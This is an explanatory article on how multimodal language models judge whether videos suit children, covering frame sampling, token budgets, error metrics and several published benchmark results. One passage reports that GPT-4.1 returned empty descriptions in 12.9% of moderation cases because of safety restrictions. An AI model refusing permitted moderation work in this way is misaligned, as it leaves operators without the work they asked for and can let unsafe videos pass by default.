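# Classifying Videos for Child Safety with Large Language Models: Fast Cuts, Busy Visuals and Cultural Context

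## How does a language model judge whether a video is safe for children?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text one small unit at a time. Many now also accept pictures, and some accept sound or video; these are usually called multimodal models. They can be used to judge whether a video is suitable for children. The model receives material from the video along with a policy, which is a set of written rules about what content is unsuitable, and writes a verdict.

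A multimodal model can classify videos zero-shot, meaning from instructions alone, which is part of its appeal. An older kind of video classifier learned each category from labelled examples, so adding a category meant collecting new ones. With a multimodal model, the operator can change the rules by editing the instructions. Developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of the task. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand harmful video, describes growing use of such models in content moderation generally.

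"Safe" refers here to what a video may do to the child who watches it. Finding images of child abuse is a separate task.

### From a cartoon to a verdict

Suppose someone uploads a two-minute cartoon about a kitten, Pip, who wants the biscuits on top of a kitchen cupboard. Pip pulls out the drawers to make a staircase, walks across a lit stove, singes its tail and falls into the biscuit tin while the other animals laugh. The stove is on screen for three seconds. The rest is a counting song, and the title is "Learn Numbers with Pip! Fun for Toddlers". The parent of a three-year-old might object even though nobody bleeds or swears, because the cartoon shows how to climb to the stove and treats the burn as a joke.

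The cartoon contains 2,880 frames, or 24 still pictures a second, and the classifier first discards most of them. Frame sampling means choosing a small number of frames to show the model, usually at even spacing, and the time between one chosen frame and the next is the sampling interval. Wu and colleagues give their models 12 frames per video, which for Pip would mean one every ten seconds, so the whole stove scene could fall between two samples. In *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, a study of AI-generated content and preschool children, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 64 frames, which for Pip would mean roughly one every two seconds.

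Speech recognition software turns the soundtrack into a transcript. For Pip, the transcript would contain the numbers from one to ten and little else, since the sizzle of the stove and the laughter are not words. Some models avoid this loss by accepting the sound itself. Speech recognition can also add text that doesn't belong, and Mi and colleagues cite earlier work in which it added unsafe text to transcripts of children's videos. Other software reads any writing on the screen. The operator adds the title and description, which come from the uploader, who usually wants the video to pass.

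The policy goes into the model's instructions. A rule that applies to Pip might be to flag any video in which a character does something dangerous that a child of three to six could copy, unless the video makes the danger clear. The instructions also specify the answer's format, for example a label, a score between 0 and 1, and a reason. A good answer for Pip would be "unsuitable", 0.8, and a sentence about the stove.

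Some language models cannot process images. For these, Wu and colleagues replace the frames with captions, which they combine with the on-screen text and the transcript. Captioning is another step where the crucial detail can be lost. The caption "A cartoon cat in a kitchen" accurately describes the decisive frame but omits the stove.

Zhang (2025), in *The Escalator Problem*, a position paper about AI assistants for blind people, writes the procedure down as four stages. The software samples N frames from the video and cuts each into patches; an encoder turns the patches and the prompt into lists of numbers; the model combines the two; and it then generates the answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. With V for the video, T for the prompt and Y for the answer, the last stage computes

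P(Y | V, T) = P(y₁ | H) × P(y₂ | y₁, H) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, H) × …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer and H is the combined representation of frames and prompt. Two practical points follow from the formula. The score is a piece of generated text like the rest of the answer, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of such videos are unsuitable; an operator has to check that against labelled videos. The order of the answer matters too. If a model writes its label first, without reasoning beforehand, the explanation comes afterwards and cannot have influenced the label.

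Zhang's main argument is that the first stage samples only N frames, far fewer than the video contains, and no later stage can recover what sampling removed. The paper supports its wider claims about motion with a handful of demonstrations, but this point needs no experiment. It applies even to elaborate systems such as that of Mi and colleagues, which splits the work among four model-driven components. The first writes questions about possible risks using rules from child-education experts, the second answers them from the pictures, the third checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and the fourth writes a structured report. The questioning can run for several rounds, but every round uses the same 64 frames.

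### Visual tokens and the token budget

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, so an encoder must first convert each picture into visual tokens. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square, or each group of neighbouring squares, into a list of numbers that takes up one place in the sequence, as a word does. *TTF* (2026), a paper on shortening such sequences, reports that the open model Qwen3-VL uses 8,192 visual tokens for 32 frames of 448 by 448 pixels. That is 256 tokens per frame, or one for every square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a stove flame 15 pixels high would share its token with whatever surrounds it.

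Long sequences are slow to process and use a lot of memory. On Qwen3-VL, the first pass over the input accounts for 70% of the wait before the first word of the answer, according to *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026). Operators therefore limit the total number of tokens, which the same paper expresses as kb ≤ B, where k is the number of token grids, b is the number of tokens in each grid, and B is the maximum total. In the simplest case, each frame makes one grid, so with B fixed, adding frames reduces the detail in each.

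*Media resolution*, a page of Google's documentation for its Gemini models, lists how many tokens video, images and sound use. In Gemini 3 and 4, a video frame uses about 70 tokens at the default setting and 280 at the high setting, a separate still image uses 1,120 by default, and sound uses 25 tokens a second. At one frame per second and the default setting, the two minutes of Pip would use about 8,400 visual tokens, plus 3,000 for the sound. The same 8,400 tokens would cover only 30 frames at the high setting, one every four seconds, or seven full-detail stills. Google recommends the default setting for most action recognition and the high setting for dense text or small details. A children's cartoon may need both, for example when a brief action happens in one corner of a busy kitchen.

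The effect of trading detail for more frames depends on the videos and on how the tokens are compressed. *Beyond Pairwise Similarity* (2026) tested this on two general video question-answering benchmarks, neither of them about children. The model LLaVA-OneVision-7B averaged 57.5 points with 32 frames in full detail. With 128 frames compressed into the same 6,272 tokens, it averaged 59.4 using the paper's own compression method and 57.0 using a rival one. Using 256 frames brought no further gain. Compression methods often rely on repetition between neighbouring frames. *TTF*, for instance, merges tokens when the same bit of scenery reappears in nearly the same place, which happens when little is moving.

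An operator doesn't have to sample the whole video at the same rate. The trade publication PPC Land describes an "agentic" mode for Gemini that can go back to a chosen stretch of video and sample it at a higher rate. PPC Land lists tight cuts among the things that sampling at one frame per second misses.

### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can fail in two ways. A false negative is an unsuitable video that it passes, and a false positive is a suitable video that it flags. The first puts the video in front of a child. The second takes away something harmless, and its maker may lose an audience for no good reason. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 videos, of which people have judged 100 unsuitable:

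| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Suitable | 40 (false positives) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged videos that are unsuitable, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsuitable videos that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so flagging every video would not give a good F1. High accuracy is much easier to achieve, since the classifier in the table gets 94% of its verdicts right, but one that passed every video would get 90%.

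Some tests use several labels, such as "frightening" and "dangerous to copy". Micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled counts for all the labels, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' separate F1 scores, which gives a rare label the same weight as a common one.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a video. Lowering it catches more unsuitable videos but usually flags more suitable ones too. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random unsuitable video scores higher than a random suitable one. Suppose two unsuitable videos score 0.9 and 0.4, and three suitable ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsuitable video scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A high AUC means the scores put videos in roughly the right order, but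 the operator may still have picked a poor threshold.

The table depends on someone having already sorted the videos correctly into suitable and unsuitable, which is a large assumption for children's videos.

### Unsuitable without breaking a rule

Most research on harmful video focuses on detecting prohibited content such as graphic violence or pornography. Mi and colleagues argue that reviewers for young children must also consider how a video tells its story, what mood it creates and what a child might take from it. A video that breaks no rule can still frighten a four-year-old, teach something false or lead a child to copy what it shows. Wu and colleagues, who study harmful video in general, distinguish between harm that is directly observable, harm that emerges only when the viewer connects the parts of a clip, and harm that depends on knowledge from outside the clip. One example of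 the last kind is a staged act that looks harmless on screen but encourages dangerous copying.

The best-known failure of automatic screening for children is Elsagate, a 2017 scandal named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. Thousands of videos on YouTube and its children's app, YouTube Kids, showed Elsa, Spider-Man, Peppa Pig and other familiar characters in scenes of violence, sex or drug use. In one, a dentist painfully pulls out Peppa's teeth. Uploaders filled the titles and descriptions with phrases such as "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", and many videos had music but no dialogue. In June 2017 YouTube banned the use of children's characters in inappropriate situations, but the ban had little effect. In November the company said it had closed more than 270 accounts and removed over 150,000 videos.

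A classifier today would encounter the same tricks at several stages of its pipeline, including a misleading title, an empty transcript, and opening frames that look like any other cartoon. Still, the worst Elsagate videos showed things that an ordinary content policy already forbids, and a person who watched one to the end would have had little doubt that it broke the policy.

Other harm is harder to write a rule for. In 2026 Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, studied 4,492 short videos that Instagram Reels, TikTok and YouTube Shorts had recommended to invented accounts of 8-year-olds and 16-year-olds. They distinguish three kinds of harm:

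- Explicit harm comes from plainly inappropriate content, such as nudity or violence.
- Implicit harm comes in the form of entertainment or advertising, as with crime clips and dark humour that may make their subjects seem normal.
- Unintended harm comes from ordinary material. A video meant to raise awareness of mental illness can distress a child who recognises the symptoms, and films of luxurious living can leave a child feeling inadequate.

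Pip's stove belongs under implicit harm. The scheme is useful for checking whether a policy has gaps, but it doesn't show how common each kind is, because the researchers derived it from themes in the videos' captions and did not sort every video into one of the three. They report that 259 of the 719 child-directed videos (36%) were unsafe. A video counted as unsafe if just one coder objected to it, and as child-directed if just one coder voted that it was, so a stricter rule could produce quite a different percentage.

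AI-generated video has made this question more pressing. *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (The Star, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on Spanish and Canadian coverage, describes a wolf cub hatching from an egg and a road-safety cartoon in which a child crossing the street turns into a balloon and floats away. A filter for violence or nudity would not flag any of these scenes. To flag the wolf cub, a policy has to cover false lessons about the world, and the model has to detect that the hatching is false.

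Child development specialists worry that preschoolers will absorb such errors, because they learn things like how balls roll and where animals come from partly by watching. This concern rests mostly on expert judgement so far. The Times reporters note that few studies have examined how short-form video affects young children.

Nobody has a firm figure for how much of this material children see. The Times found that more than 40% of the videos in one 15-minute session, which began with a CoComelon song, appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. In the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026), Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay cited the 40% as though it described recommendations after popular preschool shows in general, but one session can't support that claim. The output of a single channel is easier to measure. The channel behind the road-safety cartoon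 opened in April 2025 and had uploaded more than 4,000 videos by May 2026, about ten a day. Human reviewers could hardly watch everything if many channels uploaded at that rate, which is the practical case for automatic screening.

Gioino (2026), in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*, reports that more than 200 organisations and experts asked YouTube in April to ban AI-generated video from YouTube Kids. YouTube replied that it already limits such videos in the app to a small set of high-quality channels. But the Times had found hyperrealistic AI videos in the app, which YouTube removed after reporters pointed them out. On its main site, YouTube does not require labels on animated AI videos for children. Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, explains that in November 2026 YouTube was still not blocking AI content and users could only try to limit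 it.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated video could not determine whether a video is suitable for children. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive on the Brookings panel, said that the important difference is whether the makers designed a programme around child development, and that AI could help produce good children's programmes too. Such a detector would flag those programmes but pass Elsagate's hand-made cartoons, as well as Pip's walk across the stove if a human animator had drawn it.

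## How accurate are these models on real videos?

A multimodal model's accuracy depends heavily on the type of content it has to detect. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, missed 8% of the videos about drugs, alcohol or tobacco in one test and about 82% of the videos with nudity or sexually suggestive content in another. The most informative results come from a test of risks to preschool children, TikTok's comparison of GPT-4o with its own classifiers, and an advertising company's comparison of six models with human moderators.

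### Risks to preschool children

The test closest to Pip's case is CAVSR, which Mi and colleagues presented in July 2026. It consists of 605 AI-generated videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote. Four researchers hand-picked videos that had both a sign of AI generation and a tag such as "children" or "early education". They began with 650 and dropped duplicates, faulty files and videos that were not AI-generated. The exclusions they list account for only 25 of the 45 missing videos.

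Three experts in child education drew up a list of 26 risk labels, grouped into 6 categories, by discussing sample videos until they agreed on the boundaries. They then labelled every video independently, giving each as many labels as it needed, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged what might happen to a child of about 3 to 6 who watched the video, whether or not its maker intended it for children. Pip's cartoon would probably get "Dangerous Behavior Imitation" and "Missing Safety Cues".

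Labels such as "Distorted Biological Appearance" are common in the set, while cybersecurity risks and racial or cultural discrimination are rare. This is partly because the videos are AI-generated, and video generators often get bodies wrong. A model that does well on this set may be good at spotting extra limbs, which would not help it much with a hand-drawn cartoon.

The table gives the scores of untreated models, meaning models that worked without the questioning system that Mi and colleagues built.

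| Model | Micro-F1, 26 labels | Macro-F1, 26 labels | Micro-F1, 6 categories | Macro-F1, 6 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.6V-flash | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

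Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o are commercial models from Google and OpenAI. The others are small open models that an operator can run on its own hardware. If precision and recall are equal, a model with a micro-F1 of 0.50 misses half the true labels, and half the labels it assigns are wrong. Macro-F1 is lower than micro-F1 for every model on the 26 labels, so the models do worse on the rarer risks. Scores are higher with six categories partly because a model that picks the wrong label within the right category gets full credit.

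Even a micro-F1 of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because most of these videos have several risks. Mi and colleagues report that the first category in Gemini-3-Flash's answer is correct for 81% of videos, and that this first answer covers on average 29% of a video's true categories. One correct answer covers half of the true categories if a video has two and a third if it has three, so dividing 0.81 by 0.29 gives a rough estimate of 2.8 true categories per video. The true number could be somewhat lower, since the estimate relies on videos that Gemini got right. With 2.8 categories per video, a program that attached all six categories to every video would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.47 and a micro-F1 of about 0.64. GPT-4o's 0.59 may therefore be no better than flagging everything, and Gemini-3-Flash's 0.75 is only moderately better.

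These scores also don't quite measure what a children's app needs, which is a decision to pass or flag each video. If a model labels Pip's cartoon frightening rather than dangerous, the label is wrong, but the app still blocks the video. Gemini-3-Flash had at least one correct label among its first three for 84% of videos, GPT-4o for 68% and Qwen3-VL-8B for 55%. A simple filter might therefore catch more than the F1 scores suggest, but it might also flag many harmless videos. The published scores don't show separately how often the models flagged harmless videos.

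Mi and colleagues describe four videos to illustrate where the errors come from, comparing an untreated model with their own questioning system. Both correctly classified the easiest video, in which a cat with two heads and human features stays in plain view. Another video puts an impossible hybrid creature into a realistic scene with people. The untreated model focused on the surface of the picture and missed the risk that a small child could take the creature for a real animal. The frames contained the evidence, but the model did not infer why it mattered.

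In a third video, the decisive detail appeared so briefly that the sampled frames did not reliably capture it. Both the untreated model and the questioning system can fail on such a video, for the same reason they could miss Pip's stove.

The last example is a harmless cartoon pig that moves stiffly. The questioning system classified the stiffness as abnormal behaviour, but the untreated model did not. Mi and colleagues attribute the mistake to the component that writes the questions, which they designed to look for risks. Stiff movement is normal in cheap animation, so a system that makes this mistake could flag a lot of ordinary children's television. But four chosen examples can't show how common each kind of error is.

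### TikTok's test against its own classifiers

Platforms rarely publish figures on how well their own classifiers work. In *Optimizing GPT for Video Understanding*, Beliaev, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported figures for several of TikTok's classifiers while testing whether GPT-4o could replace them. All five researchers worked at TikTok. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results are of little use for judging what current models can do.

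The test covered seven categories that affect whether a video belongs in TikTok's main feed. Two matter for children. "Sensitive" covers nudity, body exposure and sexually suggestive content, and "shocking" covers content that may upset or disgust. Others, such as watermarks from rival platforms, are unrelated to suitability. For each category, the researchers used at least 500 human-labelled videos, half of which belonged to the category. GPT-4o received one frame every two seconds, up to 30, together with the transcript, hashtags and on-screen text. It wrote its reasoning and a score from 0 to 100.

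The published error figures are easy to misread. For sensitive content, the false-negative figure for GPT-4o is 0.41, which looks as if the model missed 41% of sensitive videos. But Beliaev and colleagues divide the number of errors by the number of videos in the whole dataset, and only half of those videos are sensitive. The share of sensitive videos that GPT-4o missed is therefore

0.41 ÷ 0.50 = 0.82, or about 82%.

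The production classifier's 0.25 converts to 50% in the same way. The table below converts all the published error figures. "Missed" is the share of videos in the category that the classifier did not flag, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of other videos that it did.

| Category | AUC, GPT-4o | AUC, TikTok | Missed, GPT-4o | Missed, TikTok | Wrongly flagged, GPT-4o | Wrongly flagged, TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
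| Sensitive | 0.73 | 0.95 | 82% | 50% | under 1% | 2% |
| Shocking | 0.91 | 0.97 | 34% | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| Clickbait | 0.79 | 0.89 | 60% | 52% | 4% | 4% |
| Useful | 0.83 | 0.90 | 16% | 44% | 36% | 6% |
| Static picture | 0.79 | 0.79 | 8% | 26% | 52% | 22% |
| Watermark | 0.76 | – | 46% | – | 4% | – |
| Unrelated clips side by side | 0.94 | – | 6% | – | 16% | – |

In a set of 500 videos with 250 sensitive ones, GPT-4o would pass about 205 of the sensitive videos (82%) as safe, and TikTok's classifier would pass about 125 (50%). Chance could shift the 82% by roughly five points either way, far too little to explain the difference. GPT-4o was almost always right when it flagged a video as sensitive, but it flagged very few.

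TikTok's classifier missed half the sensitive videos despite an AUC of 0.95, largely because its threshold was high. Beliaev and colleagues explain that production classifiers are usually conservative, to limit the effect of mistakes on users. A children's service could lower the threshold and catch many more of them. GPT-4o's AUC was only 0.73, which means it ranked a harmless video above a sensitive one in about a quarter of such pairs. A threshold low enough for it to catch most sensitive videos would therefore also flag many harmless ones.

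TikTok had trained most of its own classifiers on its labelled examples, but GPT-4o had no such training. The gap therefore shows roughly how much worse zero-shot classification was in 2024 for a category with many detailed rules. The policy for sensitive content ran to 4,023 words, and using a much shorter version closed only part of the gap. On shocking content, which had a 934-word policy, GPT-4o came fairly close to the production classifier.

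Beliaev and colleagues also describe GPT-4o as on par with the production models for static pictures, watermarks and unrelated clips. They publish production figures only for static pictures, because their simple rules for the other two worked too poorly to report. For static pictures, GPT-4o and the production model had equal AUCs, but GPT-4o missed fewer videos and wrongly flagged more than twice as many.

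### Models against human moderators

Advertisers often pay to keep their adverts away from certain kinds of video, a service known as brand safety. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested six multimodal models on this task at Zefr, a brand safety company. The test used 500 videos for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. About half of the 1,500 videos came from TikTok, a third from YouTube and the rest from Facebook and Instagram.

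The last category's name is misleading here because the models had to recognise videos made for children, not videos unsuitable for them. Children's content counts as a risk because some advertisers, such as alcohol brands, want to avoid children or have to by law. Pip's cartoon would be a positive example with or without the stove.

Professional reviewers labelled the videos, and both the reviewers and the models used at most the first 60 seconds of each one. The models received the title, any description, the thumbnail and a transcript. Gemini models also received the video file, while the GPT and Llama models instead received still frames that software selected by detecting shot changes. The researchers turned the policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

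| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on death, injury and conflict | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |
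| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |

These results are much better than those on CAVSR. The models clearly beat flagging every video, which would score about 0.71 here because 55% of the videos belong to their category. Gemini-2.0-Flash missed about as few videos as the human reviewers did, but 16% of the videos it flagged were false positives, compared with 2% for the reviewers. GPT-4o had fewer false positives but missed 36% of the videos about death, injury or conflict. For a children's service where missed videos matter most, the cheaper Gemini models would have been the better choice.

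The human score is probably somewhat too high. It comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample of the reviewers' decisions, whereas the models had to match the reviewers' labels. A model that correctly disagreed with an unchecked mistake would therefore lose a point. Levi and colleagues give one example of a human error that the senior colleague caught. A reviewer saw no link to death or injury in a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, while every model recognised the link.

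Another experiment gave the models only the text and transcript. GPT-4o scored 0.87, the same as with pictures. Gemini-2.0-Flash fell from 0.91 to 0.86 overall, and from 0.91 to 0.79 on death, injury and conflict. In 89% of the videos that belonged to a category, the reviewers found evidence in more than one of the text, the speech and the pictures, so a model that understood few of the pictures could still do well. It would have to rely on the pictures to classify a wordless cartoon with a cheerful title.

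Some of the errors suggest that the models relied too much on single words. Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama classified a video about a lawn-care company, titled "grass dealer", as drug content. The Gemini models labelled an adult video about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". That would be a serious mistake if a service used the label to decide what children see. Every model also failed to recognise a children's story told by someone in a furry animal costume.

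Human review cost about 65 cents per video, compared with about 2 cents for Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The model's cost depends on how the operator uses it. The Flash-Lite run used about 555,000 input tokens per video even though no clip was longer than a minute, probably because the researchers sent the material again for each question. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance, puts the cost of writing one description per video with Gemini-2.5-Pro at $3,444 per million videos, or about a third of a cent each.

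### Why the scores cannot be ranked

GPT-4o was tested in all three evaluations. It scored 0.39 or 0.59 on CAVSR, depending on the number of labels, and 0.87 on brand safety. TikTok's figures convert to an F1 of about 0.31 for sensitive content and 0.90 for videos that show unrelated clips side by side. The three groups may have used different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range, because TikTok's F1 was about three times as high for one category as for the other with the same version, instructions and number of frames.

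The CAVSR task is harder than the brand safety task. On brand safety, a model had to decide whether a video contained something fairly concrete, such as a cigarette, which professional reviewers can check quickly. On CAVSR, it had to choose among 26 risks, many of which depend on how a small child might understand a scene. Even child-education experts had to discuss some labels before they agreed.

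The measures differ too, since F1 depends on the classification threshold, unlike AUC. TikTok's classifier for sensitive content has an AUC of 0.95 but an F1 of only about 0.66, because it missed half the sensitive videos. Its AUC therefore can't be compared directly with Gemini's brand-safety F1 of 0.91. F1 also varies with the share of positive videos, which is about half in TikTok's and Zefr's data but usually far lower on a real platform.

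Comparing models within one evaluation is safer, since every model is tested on the same videos and labels. Gemini models beat GPT-4o on both CAVSR and brand safety. Even so, the conditions were not identical, because Levi and colleagues gave the Gemini models whole video files and GPT-4o only still frames.

### Newer models, different tests

No published test appears to have run newer models on any of these three sets. TikTok's data are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat that comparison. Zefr's *multimodal-content-moderation-data* page offers the brand-safety video dataset and an example prompt, so anyone with access to a current model could update the 2025 table. CAVSR is more recent, but its published results stop at Gemini-3-Flash and omit Gemini-3.1-Pro, which other tests from 2026 use.

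Several groups tested later models on other videos in 2026. None of these tests focused on young children, and they provide more evidence without updating the old scores.

Yang and colleagues asked models to describe videos in at most 150 words and checked whether the descriptions mentioned the events that broke the platform's rules. GPT-4.1 mentioned 36% of those events and Gemini-2.5-Pro 55%. These figures are not recall in the usual sense, because a description can leave out something the same model would have detected if asked directly. Gemini-2.5-Pro also did the scoring, which may have favoured its own descriptions. GPT-4.1's result was low partly because of refusals, with Yang and colleagues reporting that safety restrictions led to empty descriptions in 12.9% of cases. Levi and colleagues turned off the adjustable safety filters to avoid this problem. An operator has to decide in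 advance how to handle a video when the model refuses to answer, because passing it by default could let the worst material through.

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeLens* that their specially trained system outperformed GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on videos from SafeWatch, a large collection for training and testing moderation systems. The comparison is weakened because the researchers used SafeWatch's real-video test set to choose their training examples, so only its AI-generated test set was new to their system. They also checked a random sample of SafeWatch videos and found several wrong labels, which they attribute to automatic labelling without enough human review.

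The most striking results for recent models come from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. They studied videos in which every part is harmless alone but the combination is not. Suppose one scene shows a superhero putting on a cape and flying, and the next shows a small child in a cape beside an open upstairs window. Neither scene would worry a moderator without the other. In the paper's notation, S is 1 for harmful material and 0 for harmless material, and a video V with parts V₁ to Vₖ belongs to this group if

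S(V₁) = S(V₂) = … = S(Vₖ) = 0, but S = 1 for some combination of two or more parts.

Wang and colleagues collected 178 such videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, along with 122 harmless ones on similar subjects. In 128 of the harmful videos, the meaning comes from a sequence of scenes. With a general moderation prompt, Gemini-3.1-Pro caught 33% of these and GPT-5.4 caught 12.5%. Gemini wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless videos, and GPT-5.4 flagged none. In the other 50 harmful videos, the meaning comes from the combination of picture and sound. Gemini-3.1-Pro caught 18% of these, and 36% when the researchers added their written policy to the prompt. Adding the policy barely improved Gemini's results on the sequences of scenes.

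People found these videos much easier. In a study with 20 participants, those who watched whole videos from the real-world set identified 94% of the harmful ones. Those who saw only the separate parts, in shuffled order, identified 6%.

Two features of the test make the models look worse than they would on ordinary videos. The researchers deliberately chose videos that are hard to judge, and a model got credit only if another language model marked both its verdict and its explanation correct. The 33% therefore doesn't estimate how much harmful video Gemini-3.1-Pro would catch on a platform, but it does show that a strong model from 2026 could still miss a meaning that almost every adult viewer saw.

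The result is relevant to children because many dangerous ideas take more than one scene to convey. On a larger set of artificial videos of the same kind, the best category for both Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 was "risky activities", at 49% and 34%. Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on the artificial videos with different numbers of frames. Going from 8 frames to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the models had generally received the scenes they needed but failed to connect them.

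## What does a model miss when scenes change quickly?

A model can misjudge a brief scene because no sampled frame shows it, or because a frame shows it but the model fails to use it. Sampling more frames can fix only the first problem. A short calculation gives the chance that sampling misses a scene, but only experiments can show what a model does with the frames it receives. The experiments below test models on general videos, mostly with factual questions. They therefore measure a skill that a child-safety classifier needs, but not how well it judges whether a video is safe for children.

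### The chance of sampling a scene

Suppose the software takes a frame every s seconds and the important scene lasts d seconds. When the scene begins, the next sampled frame is between 0 and s seconds away. If the scene is equally likely to begin at any point, every waiting time in that range is equally likely too. A frame lands in the scene if the wait is shorter than d, so the chance is

P = d ÷ s, up to a maximum of 1.

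A two-second scene in a five-minute video can fall between the frames a model sees. TikTok's test of GPT-4o allowed at most 30 frames, or one every 10 seconds in a video of this length, which gives a 20% chance of sampling the scene. With the 64 frames that Mi and colleagues used, the interval is about 4.7 seconds and the chance is about 43%. The chance reaches 100% only at 150 frames, or one every two seconds.

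Pip's cartoon is shorter, at two minutes, so sampled frames are more likely to include a brief scene. Twelve frames would have a 30% chance of including the three-second stove scene, and 64 frames would be certain to include it. But if the tail burns for only half a second, 64 frames would include that moment just 27% of the time. The model might receive a frame of a cat near a stove but none that shows the burn.

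*Swift Sampling* (2026), a paper on choosing frames, includes a test that nearly matches the formula's assumptions. It uses generated clips of 128 frames, each with a sudden event, and checks whether any of 8 evenly spaced frames falls within a three-frame window around the event. The formula predicts a rate of 3 ÷ 16, or 19%. The measured rate was 22%, and with 60 clips of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

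The percentage applies across many videos, not to repeated runs on one video, because software that samples at fixed times picks the same frames from a video on every run.

If the five-minute video has three such scenes at unrelated points, and each has a chance p of being sampled, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − (1 − p)³ and the chance of sampling all three is p³.

| Frames in five minutes | Interval | One particular scene | At least one of three | All three |
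|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 s | 8% | 22% | 0.05% |
| 30 | 10 s | 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 4.7 s | 43% | 81% | 8% |
| 150 | 2 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repetition helps the classifier when any one of the scenes is enough to make the video unsuitable, but when the meaning depends on all of them, each extra scene makes the sampled frames less likely to include the full set. In the superhero video described earlier, the classifier needs to see both the flight and the open window. If each of those scenes lasted two seconds and they came at unrelated points in a five-minute video, 64 frames would have only an 18% chance of capturing both.

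Fast cutting makes this worse, because the scenes that belong together are also close together. Imagine a two-second shot of Pip stepping onto the stove, followed at once by a two-second shot of the burning tail. A frame can land in each shot only if the interval is less than the four seconds they last together. For two adjoining shots of d seconds each, and an interval s between d and 2d, the chance of sampling both is

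P(both) = (2d − s) ÷ s.

With 100 frames in five minutes, the interval between frames is three seconds and the chance of sampling both shots is one in three. With 64 frames, the chance is zero wherever the two shots come in the video.

Many models sample more densely than this. *Beyond Description* (2025), a test of how well models understand detailed actions, gives the default rates as one frame a second for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two for Qwen3-VL. At those rates, every two-second scene gets at least one frame, unless a limit on the total number of frames forces them further apart. At one frame a second, a half-second event has an even chance of falling between frames.

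### When one frame is not enough

The formula treats a scene as captured if at least one frame falls within it. One frame is enough to show a visible knife, but many events are recognisable only from a change between frames. The supplement to *FPS-Bench* (2026), a test of fast events, distinguishes these two cases. A person can confirm a camera flash from one frame, but also needs the dark frames between flashes to count them, and needs to see the whole movement to tell two similar martial-arts moves apart.

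*FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model misses the cause of an event. Someone removes a wooden board from between two metal rods, the rods touch, and sparks fly. Asked why there were sparks, Gemini-3.5-Flash replied that a high-voltage capacitor had short-circuited. This answer leaves out the board and the contact between the rods, though it is a reasonable guess from the sparks alone. In a children's video, a model that misses the cause could miss the dangerous act that a child might copy. For example, a frame of Pip lying beside the stove might follow a burn, a fall or a nap.

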